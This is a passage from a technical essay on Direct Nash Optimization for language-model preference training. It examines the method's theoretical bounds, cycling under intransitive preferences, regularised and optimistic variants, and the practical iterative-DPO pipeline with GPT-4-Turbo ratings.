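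Rosset and colleagues give the multiple as η R_max/(1 − σ(1)). This is too small when η R_max is well below 1, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, which makes the true multiple at least 4. Setting R_max to at least 1/η makes the step valid up to a constant factor. The target's log-ratios never exceed 1/η in magnitude, so they always fit within this range.

The next step is to turn the reward error into a policy error. For any pair, the true win-rate difference minus the implied one equals η[g(y₁) − g(y₂)]. The squared error on training pairs is of order η² R_max² log(|Π|/δ)/N, so η² cancels and the squared difference [g(y₁) − g(y₂)]² is of order R_max² log(|Π|/δ)/N on those pairs. Multiplying by C_t gives a bound for pairs with one response from the target policy and one from the fitted policy.

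The last step works because of that choice of pair. Expanding the square gives the average of g² under each policy, minus twice the product of the two averages of g. The average of g is D_KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_{t+1}) under the target and −D_KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π\*_{t+1}) under the fitted policy. Their product is never positive, so subtracting it never lowers the total, and the proof can drop that term and keep a lower bound. The remaining terms are the average squared log-ratios under the two policies, and their sum is at least a constant times the squared total variation distance.

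### Where to draw the responses

If one response in each training pair came from the target and the other from the fitted policy, C_t would be 1. Neither policy is available before training, but the current policy π_t is a good substitute. The win-rate reward is at most 1 and η log Z_t is at least one half, so a response is at most e^(1/(2η)) times as likely under the target as under π_t. When both training responses come from π_t and the fitted policy is close to the target, C_t is at most about e^(1/η), however many possible responses there are. This bound is 7.4 when η = 0.5 and rises to 485 million when η = 0.05, though the actual coefficient may then be far smaller. No such bound holds for responses from an unrelated model or an old dataset.

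Rosset and colleagues also consider rejection sampling, which draws from the current policy and discards some responses so that the rest follow the target. In the example at η = 0.5, it would keep about 76% of the draws. They conclude that the loss of the discarded responses roughly cancels the benefit of a smaller C_t, so sampling directly from the current policy is about as efficient. They expect C_t to stay well below its worst case because fine-tuning does not change a model's behaviour drastically, but they do not measure C_t.

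Direct Nash Optimization presents this as the first known theoretical result to show the importance of on-policy sampling outside methods that optimise a policy directly, such as PPO. However, the result is an upper bound, so the weaker guarantee for off-policy data does not show that off-policy training must do worse. Showing that would require a lower bound.

### Later results on coverage

Soon afterwards, *The Importance of Online Data* proved lower bounds for methods that learn scores, showing that DPO needs data covering every policy in the class, whereas RLHF needs data covering only those within a limited KL divergence of the reference. Adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, to DPO narrowed the gap in practice. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises text, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 51%, and the divergence from the reference fell from 69 to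 49. The analysis assumes that a score explains the preferences and leaves methods such as DNO to future work.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the claim about on-policy sampling, following how coverage changes from round to round. If each batch is large enough, the update produces a policy whose samples cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative.

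In the worst case, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² samples to come within ε of the target, where C measures how badly the initial policy covers the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is an upper bound on the initial distance from the target. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the 1/ε² term for the offline learner, but only a logarithmic term for on-policy DPO.

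This is the separation that Theorem 1 lacks, but it relies on the narrower assumptions of Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple linear form for the policy and a fixed reference. Kim and colleagues say that their techniques extend to other batched on-policy methods, and they cite DNO as one that benefits. They do not discuss Theorem 1, but another of their results gives a reason to think it is pessimistic. They prove that a comparable measure of error can shrink as 1/N when training fits known reward differences, as exact DNO does, instead of noisy verdicts. Theorem 1 only shows the distance shrinking as 1/√N.

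The practical difference was smaller than the theory might suggest. When Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 31.4% to 43.5%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.2%. Coverage may not fully explain the difference. They cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues in which neither coverage nor data quality alone accounted for the advantage of online training.

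Preference games need data with broader coverage than problems with scores do. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an offline method for Bradley-Terry preferences whose guarantee requires data covering only the policy it has to match. It also proves that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences. A policy's standing in a game depends on its opponents, so the data must cover their responses as well. DNO makes this easier by collecting new data each round, and that data only needs to cover the next target.

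A KL penalty towards a fixed reference also helps. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that in a game with this penalty, a learner can sample from its current best estimate, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. The penalty limits the ratio between the probabilities that any candidate equilibrium and the reference give to a response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* extends its own regret bound to such games when both responses come from the current policy and there are finitely many possible responses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives a related limit on how much the learner's estimate of the equilibrium can change. The probabilities that two rounds' estimates give to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), where η is here the inverse of the penalty's strength, so the limit grows exponentially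 as the penalty weakens.

With a weak penalty, on-policy sampling can fail badly. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the DNO paper, studies a case with two possible responses, where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays well short of the optimum for up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Nan and colleagues prove a similar result in preference games for INPO, which, like DNO, samples from its current policy and fits a KL-limited update. At β = 0.01, there is a game in which INPO has a 90% probability of remaining a fixed distance from equilibrium throughout its first 1.8 billion samples. Both groups propose algorithms that explore deliberately instead of relying on chance to produce a good response.

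These failures are compatible with Theorem 1. At η = 0.5, a response with a probability of one in a million can become at most 2.7 times as likely in the target. However good that response is, a fitted policy that never produces it is still almost exactly on target. The practical version of DNO partly remedies this by using the teacher's answers, some of which the student would rarely produce. The theorem allows pairs containing such answers but gives no reason to use them, since it favours responses from near the target.

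## Repeating the update when preferences form a cycle

An exact update always produces a policy that beats its predecessor, but a long run of such updates can lead away from the equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors with η = 0.5, the first update gave the policy (0.443, 0.397, 0.160). Against this second policy, paper still does best, winning 64% of the time, so the next update favours paper again and gives a third policy of (0.340, 0.511, 0.149). It beats the second policy 52.9% of the time. But its divergence from the equilibrium, the uniform policy, grows at every step:

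| Round t | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D_KL(uniform ‖ π_t) | Best reply and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 | paper, 65% |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 | 0.091 | paper, 64% |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.149 | 0.120 | paper, 60% |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.616 | 0.240 | 0.184 | scissors, 74% |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.757 | 0.400 | rock, 82% |
| 14 | 0.866 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.762 | paper, 89% |

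The policy cycles through the three moves and becomes more extreme over time. Paper peaks at 62%, scissors at 76% and rock at 87%. Each policy beats the one before it, but the first beats the ninth 56% of the time.

### Why the distance grows

The formula for the target gives the exact size of each outward step. Let μ be any fixed policy used for comparison. Taking the logarithm of π_t(y)/π_{t+1}(y) and averaging over the responses of μ gives

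D_KL(μ ‖ π_{t+1}) − D_KL(μ ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − P(μ ≻ π_t)/η.

Since the current policy ties with itself, log Z_t equals 1/(2η) + D_KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}). Substituting this gives

D_KL(μ ‖ π_{t+1}) − D_KL(μ ‖ π_t) = D_KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) − [P(μ ≻ π_t) − ½]/η.

The first term on the right increases the divergence from μ by the size of the step just taken. The second reduces it, but only if μ beats the current policy. In rock, paper, scissors the uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every opponent, so the second term is zero and the divergence rises by D_KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}). The first two rises are 0.021 and 0.029, which take the divergence from 0.070 to 0.091 and then to 0.120.

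Smaller steps (larger η) slow the drift but don't reverse it. Close to the equilibrium, each update at η = 0.5 raises the divergence by about a third and turns the policy about 30 degrees around the centre, so a full circuit takes 12 updates. At η = 5, a full circuit takes about 109 updates, and each update raises the divergence by 0.3%.

Swamy and colleagues saw such circling in a simulated four-legged robot trained with SPO. They divided the plane into slices, like a pizza, and defined preferences so that a run lost to any run that ended in the slice ahead of it. Within a slice, the run that ended further from the centre was preferred. The robot's final position never settled during training but moved in full circles. On average, these positions matched the even spread around the rim that they expected of the equilibrium.

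### What holds for the average

The guarantee for the average comes from the theory of *no-regret learning*. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the single choice that turned out best over all rounds. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

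DNO has only one learner. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough, because in a symmetric game two identical copies that start from the same policy would receive the same losses and make the same updates in every round. The second copy is therefore redundant. Playing itself earns the policy one half per round, so its regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = max_μ Σ_t [P(μ ≻ π_t) − ½].

Let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. Its win rate against μ is the average of theirs, so no policy beats π̄ more often than ½ + Reg(T)/T. (The error in Swamy and colleagues' theorem is 2Reg(T)/T, with preferences on a scale from −1 to 1.)

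The identity for the divergence also bounds the regret. Adding it up over T rounds cancels all the divergences from μ except the first and the last. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) limits each D_KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) to 1/(8η²). With D = D_KL(μ ‖ π_1), the result is

P(μ ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + ηD/T + 1/(8η).

A large η shrinks the last term but makes the policy slower to leave its starting point. The best compromise is η = √(T/(8D)), which gives the standard bound for Hedge:

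P(μ ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + √(D/(2T)).

In the example, the average of the first 14 policies is (0.353, 0.278, 0.369). No move beats this average more than 55% of the time, but paper beats the fourteenth policy 89% of the time.

Suppose a language model's comparison policy is D = 20 nats from the starting policy (a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural), a modest distance for an answer of several hundred tokens. To guarantee that this opponent beats the average no more than 55% of the time, the bound requires 20/(2 × 0.05²) = 4,000 iterations, with η tuned to 5. The published DNO runs had between three and six. At six iterations, the bound on the excess over one half is 1.29, which is uninformative because a win rate cannot exceed 1. With D = 20, the bound becomes informative only after 40 iterations.

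This calculation is only an illustration. The bound covers the worst case, and a real run could do much better. The estimate can also be far too low, because Algorithm 1 starts from the uniform policy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the divergence of one particular 500-token answer from that policy is about 5,200 nats, which raises the requirement to about a million iterations. A proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a bound of the same form with a looser constant, which would require about 8,000 iterations for D = 20. That proof is for a method whose preference function changes during training.

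All this assumes every fit is exact. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from Theorem 1 simply to add to the bound, but they do not prove it. An inexact fit adds the average of log [π\*_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y)] over the comparison policy μ's responses to the identity. Theorem 1 controls the error on responses that the target and the fitted policy give, so the distance it bounds barely changes when the fitted policy loses a rare response. But an opponent that relies on that response gains an advantage that later updates may never remove.

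### The talk and the paper

In the rock, paper, scissors run, the distance from the equilibrium grows in every round, even though the run has no sampling noise or fitting error. This contradicts Rosset's description of the algorithm, in a 2024 talk at the Microsoft Research Forum, as "theoretically guaranteed to monotonically approach the Nash equilibrium". Even the average does not approach it monotonically. The best reply to the average wins 54.6% of the time after 12 rounds and 54.8% after 13.

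The paper's claims are narrower than the talk's. Rosset and colleagues prove that each target beats its predecessor, and they cite Swamy and colleagues for convergence of the average. The talk combines these results into a stronger claim that neither supports. That claim is true when a score explains the preferences, because the top-scoring response has the highest win rate against every policy and so becomes more likely in every round. But the reason for using a game is to handle preferences that no score can explain.

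Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO converges only on average and that deploying the mixture is unrealistic. A developer would have to keep every policy and choose one at random for each answer. At 16 bits per parameter, 4,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 56 terabytes. Averaging the networks' weights does not average the probabilities they assign, so it cannot replace the mixture.

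Their first remedy is to deploy whichever policy does best on validation data, as Swamy and colleagues also do in their practical algorithm. This is sensible engineering, but it does not find the equilibrium. Of the 14 policies in the example, the third loses least often to its best reply, but that reply, paper, still beats it 60% of the time. Validation will find the third policy only if it uses the right opponents. If the validation opponent always played scissors, the fourteenth policy would be selected because it wins 91% of those games, although it is the easiest of the 14 to beat with paper.

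### A pull towards a fixed reference

The second remedy, in an appendix to the paper, changes the game. Each player now pays a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ D_KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Here τ sets the strength of the pull towards π_ref, which never changes, while η still sets the pull towards the current policy. Munos and colleagues introduced this game for Nash-MD, and Rosset and colleagues adapt DNO to it with a *smoothed policy*,

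π_t^τ(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1−τ/η) π_ref(y | x)^(τ/η),

a geometric blend of the current policy and the reference. The next target is the smoothed policy reweighted by exp(r_t/η), so every update starts by moving some way back towards the reference.

If the reward is based on responses competing against the current policy π_t, the convergence result again applies to the average. If they compete against the smoothed policy instead, the exact update is the same as Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. This *last-iterate convergence* removes the need to store a mixture.

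With a uniform reference, η = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the second option makes the policy in rock, paper, scissors spiral toward uniform instead of away from it. Smoothing the first policy gives (0.466, 0.310, 0.224), and updating from there gives (0.422, 0.389, 0.189). The divergence from uniform falls from 0.070 to 0.059, and then to 0.052 in the following round.

However, the penalised game generally has a different equilibrium from the original. In the example the two coincide because the uniform reference is already the solution. In other games, an opponent at divergence D from the reference can have a win rate of up to 1/2 + τD against the penalised equilibrium. Keeping the excess over 1/2 below 0.05 for an opponent at 20 nats would require τ = 0.0025 or less. A penalty this weak has little effect on the spiral. In rock, paper, scissors it overcomes the outward drift only if η is above about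 17, and even with the best choice of η, halving the divergence takes roughly 9,000 updates.

Implementing the variant is also harder, because sampling from the smoothed policy requires its normalising constant, which nobody can compute. The constant cancels in the loss, which uses only ratios of probabilities. Rosset and colleagues suggest an approximation from Munos and colleagues that blends the two models' predictions one token at a time, which requires running both models. The paper gives pseudocode for this version but no experiments.

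### Later results on the latest policy

This kind of cycling was known in zero-sum games long before language models were trained on them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) adds an analysis of repeated preference training in which the new policy supplies both the next batch of responses and the next reference. The analysis mainly covers Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. In the paper's model of training, α is the weight of the current policy in the reference, λ is the share of responses sampled from the current policy, and β is the step size. When α = λ = 1 and β = 1/η, the paper's update is the exact DNO update.

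They consider a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the stronger move wins with probability ½ + a, where a lies strictly between 0 and ½. They prove that the uniform equilibrium is unstable whenever

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

A policy that starts near but not at the equilibrium then oscillates without ever converging. With α = 1, the condition holds for any positive a, β and λ, so exact DNO is unstable in this game for every choice of η. Mixing in responses from a fixed source lowers λ, but this does not help unless the reference is also at least partly fixed.

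They also show that convergence is guaranteed for any preferences if α + (βλ/2)‖P − ½‖₂ < 1, where the norm measures the overall strength of the preferences. The first option of regularised DNO corresponds to α = 1 − τ/η, which reduces the condition to τ > ‖P − ½‖₂/2. For rock, paper, scissors in which the winning move always wins, the condition requires τ above 0.43. This is far from necessary, since a linear calculation near the equilibrium puts the threshold at about 0.09 when η = 0.5.

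For iterative DPO they report the same qualitative behaviour, and one of their equations helps to explain why. When DPO trains on pairs drawn from a distribution μ, its implied scores θ satisfy

Σ_j μ_j P_ij = Σ_j μ_j σ(θ_i − θ_j) for every response i.

The left side is the win rate of response i against μ, and the right side increases with θ_i. If μ is the current policy, DPO therefore ranks responses in the same order as DNO's win-rate reward, so it can follow a cycle when repeated over several rounds. Their convergence condition for DPO again requires α below 1. It also depends on the smallest probability that the sampling mixture gives to any response, which is practically zero for a language model.

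Without a cycle, the latest policy converges, though not always to something desirable. Chen, He and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences, where A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Under a slightly stricter form of this condition, updates with α = 1 eventually put all the probability on the top response. This is the Nash equilibrium the algorithm is meant to find, but the model would give the same answer to a prompt every time.

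Changing the update can produce last-iterate convergence without a penalty. *Optimistic* updates treat the latest change in the win rates as a forecast of the next one:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp([2r_t(x, y) − r_{t−1}(x, y)]/η).

If paper's win rate has just fallen because opponents are playing scissors more often, the optimistic update is calculated as if that win rate will fall again. Near the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors with η = 1, each ordinary update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 4%, while each optimistic update eventually reduces it by about 5%.

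Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, after an initial period, the latest optimistic policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game at an exponential rate. The step must be small enough, which in the notation here means η > 1 if some response always beats another. There must also be an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. Rock, paper, scissors meets this second condition, but a language model almost certainly does not, because an equilibrium would give zero probability to a string of random characters that loses to every sensible answer. The proved rate also scales with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, so a million equally likely responses would contribute a factor of 10⁻¹⁸.

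Optimism alone doesn't guarantee a speed of convergence that holds for all games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the latest policy under optimistic updates can converge arbitrarily slowly. The paper also gives a general reduction that converts an algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose latest policy follows that average. The reduction applies when each player's payoff is linear in that player's own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy, which is true of win rates. Combined with optimistic updates, it brings the latest policy within order log(d)/T of equilibrium after T updates, where d is the number of possible responses, provided the learner sees all the win rates. For DNO, the practical difficulty would then be representing the average policy as a single language model.

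Magnetic Preference Optimization, from 2024, is closer to an algorithm for language models. In the comparison by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, its latest policy needs on the order of 1/δ² updates to come within δ of the original equilibrium, where δ includes both players' possible gains. SPPO has the same rate, but only for the average of its policies. Both methods, like DNO, solve an inner training problem at each update. The comparison also lists EGPO, from 2025, which needs on the order of 1/δ updates, each a single gradient step.

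### How common cycles are

How much this matters for DNO depends on how often cycles occur among responses to real prompts. Xu and colleagues found them on a small share of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Chen, He and colleagues found them less often in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took a set of four responses to each of 7,497 prompts and found that 118 sets (1.6%) contained cycles and 4,924 (about two-thirds) were strongly transitive.

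These figures partly reflect how the researchers constructed the preferences. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the difference in its ratings into a probability. One pair might be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity, which can create a cycle even if every rater has consistent overall preferences. A person weighing all five attributes might produce fewer cycles. In simulations on the 118 cyclic sets, oscillations grew on average as either α or βλ increased, but the amount varied widely between sets. The simulations updated a list of four probabilities and did not train a language model.

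Huang, Li and colleagues also had to construct their cycles. They used UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the 2024 DNO experiments, and chose three responses to each prompt so that each beat the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. This shows that cycles can be built from the data, but not how often an annotator's overall verdicts would form one.

Huang, Li and colleagues ran a more telling test, of whether a preference model improves when it can represent cycles. They added a cyclic component to a score-based model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements. Accuracy rose from 55.93% to 57.63% with Gemma-2B-it as the base model, and from 70.10% to 70.95% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are small, and cycles may not explain all of them, since the researchers found signs that the added component had also learned some of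 the ordinary ranking. Scores therefore seem to capture most of what these models can learn about preferences.

For most prompts, repeated exact updates would probably concentrate probability on one or a few responses, and for a small minority they would cycle. A run of three to six iterations is too short to show much of either. In rock, paper, scissors, six updates at η = 0.5 complete half a cycle when the policy is near the uniform mix. A practical run can follow a cycle only if its annotator's ratings can represent cyclic preferences.

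## The practical algorithm, one iteration at a time

DNO-Prct, Algorithm 2 of the 2024 paper, replaces the exact algorithm's win rates with an annotator's ratings of six responses to each prompt. It uses the ratings to build pairs of responses and trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. It starts from an instruction-following model rather than the uniform policy, and it returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data rather than a mixture. All the reported DNO experiments use this version.

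### Sampling and rating

Each iteration begins with prompts that earlier iterations have not used. In their main experiment, Rosset and colleagues split the about 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback into three roughly equal parts. For each prompt, the student (the model in training) writes five responses. The teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, writes a sixth, called the *gold response*, which the researchers collect in advance.

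The student samples with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The temperature sharpens the model's choice of each token, so two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 64% and 36%. Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The five responses therefore come from a somewhat sharpened version of the current policy, in which unusual wordings are rare, whereas the theory assumes samples from the policy itself. A simple filter counts any response with heavy repetition as a bad one.

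GPT-4-Turbo is also the annotator. It receives the prompt and all six candidates in a single query. For each candidate it writes a justification of up to 100 words and gives a score from 0 to 6. Rosset and colleagues adapted the rubric from an earlier method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the student rates its own answers. It awards one point for each of these criteria:

1. The response has the form of an answer and does not repeat itself endlessly.
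2. It is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
3. It deals with a substantial part of the question without rambling.
4. It answers nearly everything correctly and directly, with few errors or wasted words.
5. It is entirely correct, covers the whole question, and is clear and succinct.
6. It is also concise, fits the question closely and shows expert knowledge.

The criteria get stricter, and an answer must meet each one before it can earn the next point. An answer with one made-up fact should score no higher than 4, however well it reads.

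Rating all six candidates together takes one query per prompt. Comparing the 15 possible pairs separately would take 15 queries, or 30 if each pair appeared in both orders to offset position bias. However, Tsai and colleagues, whose version of the single-query prompt asks for scores without justifications, found that GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or numbered them inconsistently. They discarded those replies, so the affected prompts produced no training pairs. They also always placed the teacher's gold response last, so any bias for or against that position affected it every time.

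### Building the pairs

The preferred response in a pair must score at least 5. The rejected response must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the student wrote the preferred response. Rosset and colleagues relax the margin for the student because the maximum score is 6 and the teacher's responses rarely score below 5, so a student response could almost never beat the teacher's by two points.

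Suppose the student's responses S₁ to S₅ score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 4, and the gold response scores 5. S₄ beats all five of the others. S₃ beats the three student responses that score below it. The gold response has the same score as S₃ but needs a margin of two, so it beats only S₁. This gives nine pairs: seven between student responses, one in which a student response beats the gold response, and one in which the gold response beats a student response.

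| Response | Score | Estimated win rate | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Wins minus losses | Wins minus losses without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 3 | 0.0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| S₂ | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| S₃ | 5 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| S₄ | 6 | 1.0 | 5 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| S₅ | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gold | 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

A response's estimated win rate is the share of the other five candidates it outscores, with a tie counting as half a win. The last column counts every pair whose scores differ, with no minimum score or margin.

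The DPO loss treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of three. Its reference policy is π_t, the model at the start of the iteration, so all the log-ratios are zero at first and every pair has the same weight. Each pair then pushes the log-probability of its preferred response up and that of its rejected response down with equal force. The net push on a response at the start of training is therefore proportional to its wins minus its losses.

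Without the filter, this push is exactly proportional to the estimated win rate minus one half. S₄, with a win rate of 1.0, gets a push of +5, and S₂, with 0.3, gets −2. This is a good argument for using the DPO loss here, because training on all the pairs among a set of candidates starts by pushing each response according to its win rate, without anyone having to calculate it. Rosset and colleagues similarly say that DNO-Prct needs the win-rate reward only implicitly.

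The filter weakens this link. S₃ and the gold response have the same score, but the net push on S₃ stays at +2 while the net push on the gold response, which is the teacher's answer, falls to zero. The gold response is still used as the rejected response in a pair with S₄. The push against S₁ shrinks from −5 to −3 because S₂ and S₅ score too low to be preferred responses.

The number of pairs also varies between prompts. A prompt yields none if no response reaches 5 or if all six have the same score. It yields the maximum of 12 when two student responses score 6, two more score 5 and the other two candidates score lower. Prompts with a wide spread of quality therefore have more influence on training. The UltraFeedback experiment averaged between 2.5 and 5.2 new pairs per prompt, depending on the iteration.

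Tsai and colleagues relax the margin only when a student response beats the gold response. Under their rule, the example gives six pairs instead of nine, because S₃ no longer beats S₂ or S₅, and S₄ no longer beats S₃.

### Look-back and the training step

The training set also includes up to 30% of the pairs from the previous iteration, up to 15% of those from the one before, and so on. Rosset and colleagues add this *look-back* to stop the model from returning to bad behavior it had already lost. They reuse the old pairs unchanged, without sampling new responses to those prompts. In the pseudocode by Tsai and colleagues, the percentages apply to the whole of each earlier training set, including its own look-back pairs. If every iteration produced the same number of new pairs, old pairs could then make up about 35% of the third training set.

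Look-back preserves what the model has learned and also strengthens its earlier preferences. When an old pair returns, the student probably favours the better response already. But the loss measures change relative to π_t, so the pair's log-ratios start again from zero, and training widens the gap between the two responses further. If a pair returns twice, training widens its gap three times, counting the first use.

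Old pairs also reflect old opponents, against which a response may have had a different win rate. Suppose an exact update took 77% of its pairs from the current round and 23% from the previous one, the mixture a 30% look-back gives in the second iteration. Near the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors with η = 0.5, each update would increase the divergence from equilibrium by about 40%, compared with a third when all the pairs are new. Optimistic updates have the opposite effect because they subtract the previous round's win rates. The extra divergence is not a concern when preferences contain no cycle. Look-back also appears to help in practice, since removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate in Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation.

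The student then trains on the combined set for at most one epoch (one pass through the data). Rosset and colleagues use batches of 64 pairs and set β, the coefficient of the log-ratios, to 0.1 or 0.05. They usually set the optimiser's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but found that later iterations needed a lower one. The trained model becomes π_{t+1}, which generates the responses for the next iteration and serves as its reference.

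Training for a single epoch and using new prompts each time both guard against overfitting. If prompts were repeated, a student that had memorised answers could reproduce them as supposedly new samples. New prompts don't protect against annotation errors. Each iteration builds on the previous model's outputs, so an error in one round's ratings affects every later round. Rosset and colleagues say the only remedy is to go back to the iteration where the error first appeared.

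### How often to sample again

The responses come from π_t, but the policy starts to change with the first update, so the samples represent it less and less well as the iteration proceeds. Tsai and colleagues list this among the ways DNO-Prct departs from the theory.

This would be harmless in the exact algorithm, because the target stays fixed for the whole iteration. DNO-Prct has no such target. If we take the win rates in the table at face value, the exact loss would be lowest at probabilities between 57% and 73% on the nine pairs. The DPO loss keeps falling as the probability on each pair approaches 100%, which no finite change in the policy can reach. So the policy keeps changing as long as training continues, and can end up far from the responses in its training data.

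Each iteration of the UltraFeedback experiment had between 50,000 and 103,000 new pairs. In batches of 64, that is roughly 800 to 1,600 updates before the student samples again, plus more for the look-back pairs. No DNO experiment has varied this interval while keeping everything else the same. In the closest test, Rosset and colleagues trained a variant on the pairs from all three iterations at once, and it did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on the iterations in order. They suspect that the number of iterations matters more than the number of samples in each, but did not test this thoroughly.

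Other experiments show that fresh samples help. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, that of IPO, on four public preference datasets. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online models generally had higher win rates. Their best results were also higher, even though the offline runs got a search over settings and the online runs used one fixed set. Offline training improved when its responses came from a distribution close to the starting model. DNO-Prct's first iteration uses such responses, since most of its candidates come from the starting model itself.

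In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied whether they refreshed the model that generated responses after every update, at longer intervals, or never. One set of runs used general user requests, with a reward model to select the best and worst responses. The other used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

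| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| 5 | 78.7% | not run |
| 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| 100 | too unstable | 58.9% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Model before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.6 points. On general requests, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates gave almost all the benefit of fully online training, and offline training was about 30 points behind. On mathematics, even refreshing only every 100 updates made no clear difference. So semi-online training, as Lanchantin and colleagues call it, works well. But DNO-Prct's interval is at least eight times the longest they tested, and 100 updates was already too many on general requests, the task most like DNO's.

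The number of updates is an imperfect basis for comparison. For general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues went through only 1,000 prompts about 47 times, so an interval of 100 updates covered each prompt about three times. DNO-Prct has about 20,000 prompts in an iteration and samples for each only once. Its much more varied data may let it tolerate a longer interval, but these results don't show how much longer. They support sampling again at some point, and suggest that doing so more often than DNO-Prct does would be worth trying.

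### A reference that moves

Because π_t is the reference in every iteration, the loss measures only how far the policy has moved since that iteration began. If a response's log-probability falls by five nats in each of six iterations, it falls by 30 in total, but the loss never measures a drop of more than five. Unlike classic RLHF, DNO-Prct has nothing that keeps its final model close to its first. The untested version with a fixed reference would add such a constraint.

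The exact algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy. The hard labels in the DPO loss remove that limit, so the learning rate, β and the number of updates determine how far it moves.

Tang and colleagues found that as a model moved away from its starting point, its win rate first rose and then fell, with both online and offline training. They explain this by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model that optimises an imperfect annotator's ratings eventually learns the imperfections. DNO-Prct can respond only afterwards, by returning an earlier checkpoint if validation results get worse.

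However, a fixed reference also has risks. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online training on mathematics, responses were more likely to collapse to very short lengths, which coincided with lower rewards on validation problems. Faster training also made collapse more likely. They suspect this happened because response lengths in this task fell into two groups, very short and very long. On general requests, responses tended to get longer instead. A moving reference may therefore make each iteration more stable while still allowing the model to drift over the whole run.

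### Whether it approaches an equilibrium

Rosset and colleagues draw a bold conclusion from their experiments, that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any general preferences. Among the design choices that they think make this possible are rankings based on pairwise win rates. The description of Algorithm 2 does use such win rates. It estimates the reward of a response y as

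r_t(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ_{y′} 1[y beats y′],

where K = 5 is the number of samples from the student, y′ runs over the other five candidates, and each term is one verdict from the preference function, equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Verdicts obtained in this way could form a cycle. But the annotator in the experiments doesn't give verdicts on pairs. It gives each candidate one score, so the ratings have exactly the limitation for which the paper's introduction criticises RLHF.

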